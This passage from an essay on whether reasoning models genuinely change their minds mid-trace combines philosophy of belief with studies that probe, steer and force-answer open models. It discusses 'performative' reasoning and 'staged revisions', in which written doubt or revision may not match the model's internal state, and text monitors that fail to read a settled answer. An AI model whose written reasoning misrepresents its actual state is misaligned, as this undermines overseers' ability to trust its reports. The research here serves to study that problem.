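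Another of their experiments shows that the text after the first answer improves accuracy somewhat. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer shortened its traces by 29.9% on average, but lowered its accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%.

*REIN* (2026) reports results for a system trained to reflect on a draft answer and to withhold unreliable answers. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and made 22 of 2,454 right drafts wrong (0.9%). The first rate is about 12 times the second, whereas we would expect a ratio of about 3.3 if the system had only tried again with the same chance of success. Judged only by how few drafts went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, about 3% of the total, the system would seem to have hardly tested its drafts.

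This looks like a real but weak test, since the system did not correct most of the wrong drafts. Some of them may have led it to withhold its answer, which is also a response to a failed check. It gave no substantive answer in 262 cases, mostly where the draft was wrong or unreliable.

### When a hypothesis fails

A reasoner who rejects a hypothesis has completed a test, but her beliefs may not have changed. A mathematician who supposes that √2 is a fraction may already know that it isn't. When she reaches the contradiction, she drops the supposition and keeps her belief. In other cases, the test adds a belief without removing one, as when a detective with no view about the gardener learns that he was abroad.

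Interrupting a reasoner can show whether an answer is only a hypothesis. If a detective has just said "suppose the gardener did it" and must make an arrest at that moment, she will name him only if he was already her best guess. While preparing training data, Kang and colleagues forced a model to answer at the points where candidate answers appeared in its reasoning, and it gave a different answer in fewer than 0.5% of cases. However, they had chosen only traces that repeated the right answer more than six times, and the model could have just copied it. A wrong answer that appears only once might be easier to abandon.

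Suppose a model writes "The answer is 12", then recounts and gets 15. If it would have replied "15" when stopped just before the recount, then 12 was at most a supposition, and the recount only finished testing it. If the model favoured 12 until the recount came out at 15, then the test also changed its mind by overturning its best guess.

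## The intermediate answer as a provisional degree of confidence

A model that favours 12 while it goes on checking may not believe 12 outright. It may only have a credence in 12, say 0.7, which lasts until the next step raises or lowers it. Whether this differs from believing 12 depends on whether anyone can believe an answer while still working on the question.

### Belief as the end of inquiry

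Jane Friedman (2019), in *Inquiry and Belief*, argues that nobody can coherently believe an answer to a question while still inquiring into it. To inquire, for her, is to have a question open in thought, as people do when they wonder or deliberate. Searching a crime scene isn't enough, since an actor preparing for a role could copy everything a detective does without trying to find anything out.

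Friedman's main example is the fictional detective Inspector Morse, who is called to the house of a doctor who has been shot. An old enemy has planted false memories that convince Morse he shot the doctor himself. To hide this, he questions witnesses and takes notes as usual, but he isn't trying to find out who did it. Friedman concludes that one ought not to believe a complete answer to a question and inquire into it at the same time. This would explain why it sounds strange to say "Morse killed the doctor, but I wonder who killed the doctor".

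A high credence doesn't close a question in this way. If someone tosses four fair coins out of sight, your credence that at least one landed tails should be 15/16, but you can still reasonably wonder whether they all landed heads. Friedman therefore denies that belief is just high credence.

If she is right, a coherent model that was still inquiring when it wrote "The answer is 12" did not believe that the answer was 12. But her principle describes how a thinker ought to be, and she accepts that people sometimes break it. Someone who knows where the keys are can lose track of that fact for a moment and wonder where they are. A model might be incoherent in the same way.

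A belief can close a question even if it doesn't last. Friedman says that a fully rational person who wants to double-check an answer drops the belief and then reopens the question. The handshake model might have closed the question with "The answer is 12" and reopened it with "Wait", in which case it had a belief to give up. A sceptic who uses Friedman's view to deny that the model changed its mind would have to show that the question stayed open the whole time.

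### Checking what one already believes

Other philosophers think a person can keep a belief while checking it. Woodard (2024), in *Why Double-Check?*, describes Riley, a student who solves an equation in an exam, gets $x = 15$ and so knows the answer. At the end of the exam, Riley puts 15 back into the equation to become more confident. Woodard sees no reason to say Riley stops knowing the answer in the meantime. People also check what they know to be certain of it, or to guard against different kinds of error, as when scientists confirm a result with a second type of microscope.

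She also compares two students who know the same answers. Alysha has prepared well and has time to check hers, while Brad doesn't. If checking meant giving up a belief, and knowledge requires belief, Alysha would know less than Brad while she was checking, which seems wrong.

Both sides agree that some checks aren't inquiries. One of Woodard's characters is certain that she has bought cinema tickets and looks up the confirmation only to reassure a friend. In *Checking Again*, Friedman compares some repeated checks, such as jiggling a lock a few extra times, to a tic. Some of the passages in which a model reaffirms an answer may not be inquiries either.

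A defender of Friedman could say that Riley is asking a different question, such as "Do I know that $x = 15$?" Woodard replies that this confuses Riley's reason for checking with what Riley is checking, which is whether $x$ is 15. Requests for confirmation raise the same difficulty. Millson (2020), in *Seeking Confirmation*, finds it plausible both that we shouldn't believe an answer while inquiring into it and that we may believe it when we want to confirm it. He calls this conflict a puzzle. Arianna Falbo resolves it by rejecting the first claim. She holds that inquiry aims at improving one's epistemic position, which is still possible after one knows the answer.

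There may also be an intermediate position, on which the reason for checking matters. In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, Palmira argues that people who get evidence that their own thinking may have gone wrong ought to double-check, and he uses this duty to explain why they may not simply keep their belief. Riley has no such evidence and is only being careful.

Woodard's examples are hard to explain away, and they make it risky to infer from a recount that the model didn't believe 12. But even Friedman accepts that someone can believe an answer at one moment and check it the next. The dispute is about what state the checker is in while checking, and about reasoners who have not yet settled the question.

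### The detective and the logic student

In *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, Staffel describes what such reasoners have instead of belief. She distinguishes collecting evidence from working out what it shows, and focuses on the second.

In her first example, Manny has committed a murder and planted evidence to frame Fred. Detective Fletcher looks over the evidence and becomes 90% confident that Fred did it. Then, without finding any new evidence, she thinks harder about what she has and notices details that don't fit, and her confidence drops to 2%.

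In the second case, Una, a beginner in logic, has to say whether a formula is a tautology, true whatever the truth values of its parts. She starts out 50% confident that it is. She then makes a truth table, which goes through every combination of those values, but this raises her confidence only to 80% because she isn't sure she has filled it in correctly. After proving the formula by another method, she becomes virtually certain.

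Staffel calls Fletcher's 90% and Una's 80% transitional attitudes. A thinker holds these towards the possible answers to a question while she is still working out what her evidence shows. The attitudes she has when she finishes are terminal, and they can be beliefs, credences or suspended judgements. In a variant of the first case, Fletcher finishes going through the evidence and is only 50% confident that someone framed Fred. That is a terminal attitude, because she can get no further without returning to the crime scene.

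Staffel denies that beliefs can be transitional, but her argument depends on Friedman's view that a belief settles the question. She invites readers who disagree to use their own account of belief in her framework. Someone who agrees with Woodard could therefore say that Riley has a belief while checking, and still accept that Una has only a credence after the truth table.

People use transitional attitudes differently from terminal ones. Transitional attitudes have what Staffel calls a "throwaway" character, since the thinker replaces them as soon as the reasoning moves on. People don't usually revise their other opinions based on them, and hesitate to assert them. Someone asked halfway through might say that they can't tell yet, or that one answer looks likely but they need to think more.

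How a model uses an intermediate answer is better evidence of whether the answer is provisional than how the model words it. Training shaped the wording of reasoning traces, and nobody is waiting to act on an intermediate answer, so a model has less reason than a person to mark it as provisional. In the handshake trace, "The answer is 12" seems terminal from its wording, but the model doesn't use 12 in anything that follows, which fits Staffel's description of a throwaway attitude.

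A transitional credence can still guide a person's thinking. Una looks for a second proof because she is only 80% confident. If she had become certain after the truth table, she might have moved on to the next formula. If a model's confidence in 12 similarly affects whether it keeps checking, the model is doing more than trying 12 out.

Transitional attitudes also differ from hypotheses and acceptance. Staffel notes that a transitional credence, unlike acceptance, responds to how the evidence looks so far, and that we don't seem able to choose it. She adds that a thinker has transitional attitudes to all the answers that are still possible. A model with a credence of 0.7 that the answer is 12 would also have credences in 15 and every other remaining answer, even though the trace mentions only 12.

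### Finished on one point, unfinished on another

During an inquiry, people can reach terminal attitudes on smaller questions. For example, Fletcher sees that the cigarette ends at the crime scene are Camels, the brand that Fred smokes. But these have filters, and she has only seen him smoke unfiltered ones, so she becomes very confident that he didn't drop them. This credence is terminal because it ends her reasoning about the cigarettes, even though she is still reasoning about the murder.

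The handshake trace also contains a sub-question, which is how many people each person greets. The model writes that each person shakes hands with 4 others, then multiplies 4 by 6 without checking the 4. It uses 4 as a premise, as we would expect if it had settled the sub-question. When it later writes "5 others to greet, not 4", it may be changing its mind about that, even if its attitude to 12 was only ever provisional. The argument against a change of mind concerns answers to the user's question, so it could be correct about 12 even if the model did change its mind about 4.

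How confident someone is doesn't show whether they have finished reasoning. Una is 80% confident after the truth table and carries on, but a less careful student might be just as confident and hand in the answer. Staffel concludes that we can tell the two kinds of attitude apart only by looking at the whole procedure the thinker is carrying out. She accepts that there may be borderline cases and leaves it to empirical research to find out how minds keep track of whether reasoning is complete. She also thinks an attitude can change its role. If someone finishes with a credence of 0.7, suspects a mistake and starts again, her credence is still 0.7 but has become transitional.

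A reasoning model also follows a procedure, but one that involves chance. After "The answer is 12", the software might draw "wait" or the marker that closes the trace. If both were likely, there would be no fact yet about whether the model had finished.

### Whether reasoning creates new evidence

One objection to Staffel is that reasoning creates evidence. When Una completes the truth table, she gains a new reason to think the formula is a tautology. Perhaps, then, her 80% confidence was the final result of considering the evidence she had at the time, and the second proof gave her more evidence. If so, the attitudes that Staffel calls transitional would be a series of terminal ones.

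Staffel replies that this objection leaves no difference between having evidence and recognising what it shows. Fletcher could naturally say that she first thought the evidence incriminated Fred, and then realised that it never had. If her reasoning had created new evidence, she would be wrong about this. The objection also implies that her evidence supported no answer at all before she began to think, although we usually suppose that evidence can support a conclusion nobody has drawn yet. Staffel allows that reasoning may sometimes produce new evidence, since she only needs some cases where it doesn't.

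Neither Una's notes nor the model's lines change what the original problem implies. If six people all shake hands with each other once, there are 15 handshakes, whatever the trace contains. The objection seems stronger for a reasoning model because a line such as "6 × 4 = 24" enters the context in the same way as the user's question did, but Una also reads her truth table off the page.

Even if this objection is right, it doesn't support scepticism about changes of mind. If the model's attitude to 12 was terminal given what it had written so far, then it had reached a conclusion, and the recount replaced that conclusion with another.

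### Rational for the time being

Under standard theories of rationality, people should believe what their whole body of evidence supports, and Fletcher's evidence supported Fred's innocence from the beginning. Bayesian principles also require certainty in every logical truth, so Una's 80% confidence violates them. Staffel thinks both women are reasoning well. It would even have been irrational for Fletcher to think Fred innocent before she noticed anything wrong.

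In her later book, *Unfinished business*, Staffel (2025) distinguishes two kinds of rationality to match the two kinds of attitude. She calls them "pro tem" (Latin for "for the time being") and "pro toto".

A credence of 0.7 in 12 would probably fail even a provisional standard of rationality, because the model miscounted, whereas someone had set out to deceive Fletcher. But an attitude doesn't have to be rational to be transitional, so we can't tell from the mistake whether the model leaned towards 12.

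### Running out of time

In another version of Una's story, she runs out of time just after starting her second proof. She is still 80% confident and quickly writes "tautology" on the test sheet.

Forced answering puts a model in much the same position, because it has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far. If it replies "12", that doesn't show that it believed 12, just as Una's answer doesn't show that she had made up her mind. Her 80% is still a transitional credence, and she might yet finish the proof.

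The reply also doesn't show how confident the model was, since Una would have written the same word at 55% or 99% confidence. A researcher can recover some of this information by forcing an answer repeatedly or by looking at the probabilities the model gives to different replies, though these also reflect how it tends to phrase things.

An important difference is that Una knows she has been interrupted and, if her teacher asked, could say that she hadn't finished checking. When researchers insert the marker that normally ends a trace, the text looks as if the model had finished on its own. The model may then answer as it would after a completed trace, with no sign that the answer was provisional. Asking the model how confident it is, without telling it to stop, avoids some of these problems.

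### Asking a model how confident it is

Cheng and colleagues did this with three open 32-billion-parameter models: Olmo 3, Qwen 3, and a model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The models wrote about 9,400 traces on mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, and the researchers used their rule to locate the answer proposals in each trace.

| Model | One distinct answer in the trace | Average number of proposals in those traces | More than one distinct answer |
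|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 84% | 8.6 | 16% |
| Qwen 3 | 89% | 6.0 | 11% |
| DeepSeek distilled | 88% | 4.7 | 12% |

Most traces therefore look more like Una's reasoning than Fletcher's. The model reaches an answer, goes over it several times and keeps it. If the model has credences, this repetition may make it surer of the answer without changing its mind.

To measure confidence, Cheng and colleagues stopped the trace after each proposal and added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They didn't just take the digit that the model was most likely to write. They averaged all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities:

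$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot p(d)$$

If the model gave "8" a probability of 0.5, "7" a probability of 0.3 and "5" a probability of 0.2, its stated confidence would be 4 + 2.1 + 1 = 7.1.

If models stop once they are confident enough, they should state higher confidence at the last proposal in a trace than at earlier ones. They did, but only slightly. The rank correlation between stated confidence and being the last proposal was 0.15 across all proposals and 0.22 among proposals within the same trace. Because a proposal is either the last one or not, the highest possible values were 0.59 and 0.57 rather than the usual 1. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the correlation across all proposals was almost zero.

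The researchers' rule for selecting proposals may have weakened these correlations. It excluded hedged guesses in the middle of a trace, where confidence is probably low, but included a hedged sentence if it was the model's last statement on the question. This removed some low-confidence sentences from the group where the model continued, but not from the group where it stopped.

### Two directions in the activations

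Stated confidence may also poorly reflect whatever state lies behind it. To look for that state, Cheng and colleagues computed a confidence direction, the difference between the average activations for proposals with high and with low stated confidence. They measured these activations at the end of the confidence question. They built a commitment direction similarly, by comparing activations at last proposals with those at earlier ones.

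They then steered the models along each direction at 500 proposals per model, half of them last proposals, and measured the probability that the next word would be a backtracking word, such as "wait" or "but". In ordinary traces, such words followed 52% to 62% of earlier proposals, depending on the model, but under 2% of last ones. The table shows the average effect of pushing towards confidence or commitment, then of pushing away from it.

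| Model | Direction | Change in probability of a backtracking word (percentage points) | Change in stated confidence (0 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | −22 / +36 | +1.2 / −3.5 |
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | −30 / +26 | +0.6 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | Confidence | −22 / +42 | +1.0 / −3.3 |
| Qwen 3 | Commitment | −24 / +40 | +0.6 / −0.6 |
| DeepSeek distilled | Confidence | −34 / +40 | +0.9 / −5.2 |
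| DeepSeek distilled | Commitment | −38 / +43 | +0.3 / −0.3 |

Both directions strongly affected backtracking, even though the researchers found the confidence direction without using information about backtracking. Only the confidence direction had much effect on stated confidence. The increases it produced look small partly because stated confidence in many proposals was already near the top of the scale.

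The researchers tested two simpler explanations for this result. The first was that a model asked for its confidence just reports how likely it is to write "wait" next. But a third direction, built from that likelihood, had little effect on stated confidence, although it changed backtracking more than the other two did. The second was that the confidence direction only distinguishes late proposals from early ones. But when the researchers matched the proposals by position, which removed 83% of the difference in position, the direction kept 89% of its effect on backtracking.

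Steering had larger effects when it continued beyond a single token. Steering the models towards confidence from an earlier proposal onwards shortened the rest of the trace by about 1,300 tokens on average and led to about four fewer further proposals. Steering them away from confidence added about 2,500 tokens and nearly five proposals. These changes had little effect on accuracy.

In one mathematics problem, Olmo 3 proposed the correct answer, 107, but its trace immediately raised the possibility of a smaller number. When the researchers regenerated the sentence while pushing the model towards confidence, it gave 107 as its final answer and ended the trace.

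The state seems to be more than the tone of the latest sentence. When an earlier proposal was normally followed by "wait" or a similar word, replacing it with a more confident sentence, such as "Therefore, my final answer is 107", changed the probability of backtracking by at most about 6 percentage points. Steering at the last token of the original sentence cut it by 48 to 71 points. But wording had some influence. Replacing a last proposal with a hedged one raised the probability of backtracking by about 30 points, and adding a second, confident proposal after the original made models end the trace soon afterwards more often than steering did.

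### A credence or a stopping signal

These experiments show that something in the models can control whether they keep checking, but they don't show that it is a degree of confidence in the answer. A kitchen timer also controls when a cook takes a cake out of the oven, but it doesn't represent how likely the cake is to be done.

The commitment direction looks more like the timer, because it changes whether the model continues reasoning but has little effect on the confidence it states. In Olmo 3, the words most closely associated with one end of this direction include "However" and "But", while the other end is associated with the start of the marker that closes the trace. The confidence direction has words such as "questionable" at one end and "flawless" at the other. The two directions are also almost at right angles where the confidence direction affects backtracking most. Staffel asked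 how a mind keeps track of whether it has finished reasoning, and these models may do so with a signal that is partly separate from their confidence.

The confidence direction is a better candidate for a credence, since it affects what the model writes about the answer as well as whether it continues. If it represents a credence, lowering it should make the model more likely to abandon the answer. Cheng and colleagues looked at wrong proposals on problems where the model had also proposed the right answer at some point. Olmo 3 ended with the same wrong answer in 80% of continuations without steering, 87% with steering towards confidence and 73% with steering away from it. In the other two models, steering away from confidence lowered the figure by only 2 to 4 points. These changes are as predicted but small, and a model that reasons for longer has more chances to change its answer anyway.

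The evidence doesn't yet show that the state is about a particular answer. If it were a credence in 12, and the model took only 12 and 15 seriously, becoming more confident in 12 should make the model less confident in 15. General assurance could instead make it more confident in any answer it was asked about. The confidence direction was very similar across all five sets of questions, which fits either possibility. Cheng and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had just proposed. A better test would be to steer the model after "The answer is 12" and ask how confident it is in 15 as well as 12. If its confidence in both answers went up, the state would not be a credence in 12.

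Steering also shows only what a state can do when it is deliberately altered. The researchers therefore measured how active the confidence direction was at each proposal in unsteered traces. In Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, this activity predicted stopping better than stated confidence did, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. In the distilled DeepSeek model, activity did not correlate with stopping, though in all three models stronger activity was associated with a lower probability of a backtracking word. The distilled model had learned by imitating traces, while the other two had been through reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. Reinforcement learning may strengthen the link between confidence and stopping, but nobody has yet tested this by tracking the direction during training.

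Where the link holds, an intermediate answer comes with a state that affects how the reasoning continues, as Una's 80% affects hers, so it is hard to dismiss every such answer as a mere string of words. It also suggests that the model isn't done with many of these answers when it writes them. The probability of a backtracking word after a proposal was mostly either below 0.1 or above 0.9, and where it was above 0.9, the model was almost certain to continue reasoning in some way.

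Models also sometimes stop before they are confident. Some unsteered traces end with a remark like "Given how much time I have spent, I think I will go with X". The model stops much as Una does when her time runs out, and its final answer may be as provisional as the earlier ones.

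## Whether the final answer was settled before the visible revision

A model may stop while its answer is still provisional, or keep writing long after its answer is fixed. If the handshake model had settled on 15 before it wrote "The answer is 12", the recount changed only the text. This is the easiest to test of the sceptic's reasons for denying that the model changed its mind, because researchers can try to read a model's answer before the trace ends.

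### Keeping an answer or staging a revision

Researchers often find that a model settled its final answer early, meaning that nothing later in the trace changed it. Two very different traces can both fit this description.

Suppose a model calculates that there are 15 handshakes, writes "The answer is 15. Wait, let me check", redoes the sum and gets 15 again. If the check could not have changed the answer, it was unnecessary, and the "wait" may have expressed no doubt. The model kept its answer, so it didn't change its mind, but it has just the kind of commitment that the sceptic says is missing.

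In the handshake trace, the model first states 12 and ends with 15. If it had already settled on 15 when it wrote "12", the revision was staged, because the text shows a change that did not happen in the model. This could occur without deception if random sampling happened to produce the token "12", much as the juror Ella left out a "not".

| What the model favoured when it stated its first answer | What the trace states | What happened |
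|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15, then 15 again | The model kept its answer |
| 15 | 12, then 15 | The model staged a revision |
| 12 | 12, then 15 | The model changed its mind |
| Neither | 12, then 15 | The model made up its mind |

Early settlement supports the sceptic only if the revision was staged, meaning that the model still favoured 15 when it wrote 12. Evidence that it favoured 15 near the beginning doesn't show this, because the miscount might have changed its answer to 12 before it returned to 15.

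### Reading an answer from an unfinished trace

Boppana and colleagues used three methods to read answers from unfinished traces. They studied the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The four-option multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad knowledge test, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They treated each paragraph of a trace as a step.

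Their first method was a probe. One that read the activations at a single token did little better than chance, identifying the model's final answer 31.85% of the time. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which pools the activations from all the tokens so far. In outline, it computes

$$P = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_t w_t\, V h_t\Big)$$

Here $h_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, and $w_t$ is the weight the probe gives that token. The weights add up to 1, so a few informative tokens can outweigh hundreds of others. The matrix $V$ turns the activations into a score for each option, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers trained the probe on traces cut at random points, with the model's final answer as the target, whether or not it was correct.

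On MMLU, the best probe for R1 identified the final answer 87.98% of the time, averaged over all positions in the traces. The same kind of probe trained on random labels was correct 28.24% of the time, so the best probe was not simply solving the questions itself.

For forced answering, they cut the trace after a step and started the reply for the model, so that the next token should be a letter from A to D. They then compared the model's probabilities for the four letters. This shows what the model would actually reply, but the model doesn't normally encounter such a sudden stop. In smaller models distilled from R1, forced answering did much worse than the probe.

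The third method used only the text. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the question and the trace so far and predicted which option the first model would choose. Under its instructions, this monitor was not to solve the question or treat discussion of an option as support for it, and was to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear indication.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but the text doesn't show it. In a summary of the work, they say they don't mean to accuse the models of deception.

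The monitor can miss the final answer in two ways. If it replies "N/A", the text hasn't yet favoured any option. If it names a different option, the text seems to favour that one, as "The answer is 12" does. Only the second kind of miss could be part of a staged revision, but the published accuracy figures combine the two. The monitor is also instructed to be cautious, which makes "N/A" more likely and widens the gap between what the text shows and what the other methods find.

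### Easy questions and hard ones

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering often identified the final answer from the start of the trace, while the monitor could not do so until later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started close to chance and improved gradually.

The researchers quantified this by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace. A gap near 0 means the two accuracies rose at about the same rate.

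| Model and questions | Gap between probe and monitor | Gap between forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the harder questions, R1's written progress almost matched its internal progress. For GPT-OSS, the gap between the two fell by only about half. The measure compares rates of improvement, so a probe that stayed ahead of the monitor by the same margin throughout would also score 0. R1's text may therefore still have left out information that the probe could read, despite the low figures.

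Which questions are easy depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, the probe's accuracy for the smallest distilled model (1.5 billion parameters) started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A large model may recall an answer that a small one has to work out.

At the beginning of R1's traces on GPQA-Diamond, the probe and forced answering both missed the eventual answer 40% of the time. If R1 had stopped there, it would often have chosen a different option, though perhaps only as a guess. Those traces show no sign that the final answer was in place from the start.

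One of the researchers' MMLU examples shows the opposite case. The question was what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B over 90% confidence before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term, went through all four options three times, and answered B. The remark about recalling may be misleading, but B seems to have been R1's answer from the start, so R1 kept its answer and did not pretend to revise it.

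Boppana and colleagues point out that it may also be rational for a model to keep writing after it reaches confidence, if only accuracy matters and there is no penalty for using more tokens. When they stopped R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. The remaining text therefore made little difference to most answers.

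### Second thoughts in confident traces

If expressions of doubt were only for show, they might be as common in traces where the model's confidence was high throughout as in other traces. Boppana and colleagues used the monitor to label three kinds of "inflection points": backtracks, where the model corrects earlier reasoning; realisations, where a new insight changes the direction of its reasoning; and reconsiderations, where it expresses doubt about what it has written.

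They then picked out the MMLU traces in which the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. There were 215 such traces out of 522 from R1 and 124 out of 514 from GPT-OSS. The table shows the number of inflection points per step.

| Type | R1, steadily confident | R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, steadily confident | GPT-OSS, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
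| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtrack | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| All | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Second thoughts appeared in R1's reasoning traces about once every 50 steps when it was steadily confident and once every 22 steps otherwise. This is good evidence that these second thoughts have some connection with uncertainty, and it counts against treating every "wait" as a meaningless habit.

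The paper's abstract, however, overstates the difference when it describes inflection points as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. R1's overall rate of 0.038 inflection points per step implies that the steadily confident traces contained about 28% of its steps and about 15% of its inflection points. The same calculation for GPT-OSS puts about 10% of its inflection points in such traces.

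Not all of the other traces contained large shifts, either. If the probe's confidence started at 85% and climbed smoothly to 95%, the trace would fall into that group. To support the abstract's wording, the researchers would need to separate traces with large shifts from those that fell just short of 90%.

Besides replaced answers, inflection points include corrected steps in the working and doubts that the model raised about its answer and then dismissed. A steadily confident trace that contains a reconsideration may therefore be one in which the model checked an answer and kept it.

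### Whether the words and the state change together

In one of R1's traces, the text and the probe did change at about the same time. The question was what `print tuple[0]` outputs in Python 3, where `tuple` is a list of five items beginning with "abcd". At first, the probe favored option B, which fits the older Python 2, and its confidence in B rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, the trace turned to Python 3 and mentioned a difference between the versions. R1 corrected its earlier reasoning in the text, and the probe moved sharply to option C.

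If the probe is a fair guide to what R1 favoured, R1 changed its mind rather than staging a revision. It strongly favoured B, then moved to C for a reason that appears in the text. But the researchers chose this trace as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how often such changes happen.

To look for a general pattern, they checked whether inflection points tended to occur within 10 steps of a shift, defined as a change of 20% in the probe's leading probability between two consecutive steps. In R1's MMLU traces, inflection points were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one. Shifts were not noticeably more common after inflection points, and GPQA-Diamond did not show the same pattern.

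The results for GPT-OSS are harder to interpret. The main analysis suggests that the model's inflection points came before shifts. But in a further analysis of its MMLU traces, reconsiderations followed 59% of shifts and 35% of stretches without a shift, and the trend reversed on GPQA-Diamond. The results also changed considerably with the size of the shift and the length of the window. Boppana and colleagues conclude that inflection points do not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe.

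These inconsistent results don't show that the revisions were staged. The measure of a shift is crude because it counts a fall from 95% to 75% even if the same answer stays in the lead. When a shift comes a few steps before the words, the model may have switched answers before writing "wait", as people often change their minds before they speak. If the handshake model favoured 12 when it wrote "12" and moved to 15 just before "Wait", its final answer was settled before the visible revision, but it still switched answers. The revision was staged only if the model had settled on 15 before it stated 12.

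### A measure that follows the right answer

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared the timing of internal and written answers in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, three of them distilled from R1. They used the logit lens, which converts the activations at a layer into token probabilities, as if the model had to write its next token from that layer. At the end of each step, they recorded the probability of the correct answer's token and treated the model as committed if it was above 0.3.

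A program also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. The two readings agreed at a step if the model was committed and the answer had appeared, or if neither was true. Averaged over seven sets of reasoning problems, they agreed at 61.9% of steps, but agreement varied widely with the type of problem. For Qwen2.5-32B, agreement was 4.4% on ProsQA, where the model has to find a path through a network, and 89.7% on a set of questions that mostly test knowledge.

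Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 mismatches into overlapping types. They classified 58.0% as "confabulated steps", which they describe as reasoning that continues after the model has committed to an answer. In one ProsQA trace from a distilled 32-billion-parameter model, the probability of the correct answer was above 0.8 from the first step, and the model kept tracing paths for more than 30 steps after that.

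The formal definition is looser than this description. A mismatched step counts as confabulated if the correct answer's probability changes by less than 0.02 from one step to the next, whether that probability is high or low. If it stayed near zero after the correct answer had appeared in the text, those steps would count too, even though the model showed no sign of commitment.

Li and colleagues checked 1,704 confabulated steps from 314 traces and found an average probability of 0.851, so most of these steps did follow an apparent commitment. They also report that the committed answer never changed during these steps, but this is less informative than it sounds because a step with a large change in probability would not have counted as confabulated. Across the full data, they estimate that 85.4% of confabulated steps came from traces where the model had not committed at least two steps before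 stating the answer. They take this to show that confabulated steps are not just a result of unusually early commitment, but it also casts doubt on whether all of the 58.0% followed a commitment.

A more basic problem with using these figures to study changes of mind is that the measure tracks only the correct answer, which is 15 in the handshake trace. The table shows what the measure would record when the model writes "The answer is 12".

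| What the model favours | Probability of 15 | Has 15 appeared in the text? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Low | No | Match |
| Neither | Low | No | Match |
| 15 | High | No | Mismatch |

A model that firmly believed 12, recounted, and came to believe 15 could therefore score 100%, provided that the probability of 15 rose as the text reached it. The measure would not detect the belief in 12 or its loss. A staged revision would produce a mismatch, as would a trace that never mentioned 12 and worked steadily towards a 15 the model had favoured all along, so the 58.0% does not estimate how many revisions are staged.

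Another type of mismatch, "contradictory states", made up 15.5% of the total and may be more relevant. In one example, Qwen 3.5 9B gave option B a probability of 0.72 while its trace endorsed option C. However, a trace can qualify without endorsing a rival answer, because the detector flags confident disagreement about whether the correct answer has appeared. Contradictory states were also strongly correlated with early commitment (0.937).

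Separate evidence suggests that some of the text after commitment has little effect on the final answer. When Li and colleagues replaced a confabulated step with text from another trace, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for other steps. The result depended on the task. On logical deduction problems, cutting a trace at a confabulated step gave accuracy 8 points higher than cutting it nearby, but there was almost no difference on mathematics or GPQA-Diamond. On another set of logic problems, replacing confabulated steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so those steps did affect the answer there.

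### Catching an answer that was held and dropped

Forced answering can detect a rejected answer if researchers record whatever the model replies and not only whether it is right. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence in traces from three open models. They sorted the replies by comparing the model's confidence with a threshold:

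$$\tau = p_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_n - p_0)$$

Here $p_0$ is the model's confidence when it answers without any reasoning, and $p_n$ is its confidence after the whole trace. If these were 0.2 and 1, the threshold would be 0.6. A reply with confidence below the threshold was a "no-guess". A reply with confidence above it was a "final-guess" if it matched the final answer and a "mid-guess" if it didn't. If the handshake model replied "12" with a confidence of 0.7 when cut off before the recount, that would be a mid-guess.

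A substantial share of GPT-OSS 20B's traces on MATH-500 contained at least one mid-guess, with an average confidence of 0.69. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. When the model attempted a problem again, it tended to make the same mid-guesses. The typical overlap between the sets of mid-guesses in two traces of the same problem was 0.71, where 1 would mean identical sets. Random slips would not recur so consistently, so it looks as though the model had reached particular answers and later abandoned them.

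In most traces, confidence also jumped after a single sentence, which Scalena and colleagues call the commitment boundary. This boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in many of the traces from Google's Gemma 4 and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS 20B. Mid-guesses almost disappeared after it, although the models often kept writing doubts about their answers and rechecking them. A trace can therefore contain a real revision before the boundary as well as later checking that has no effect on the answer.

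The researchers tested the boundary by changing numbers in the traces of GPT-OSS 20B on competition mathematics. The model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. If the answer had been fixed before the reasoning began, errors in the early reasoning should have mattered much less.

Scalena and colleagues left out cases where the model was already right without reasoning, or where the reasoning did little to raise its confidence in the correct answer. Staging is most likely in those cases, because a model that already has its final answer could still write a different one first. Their results show that models do hold answers and then drop them, but because of this selection, they don't show how often that happens compared with staging.

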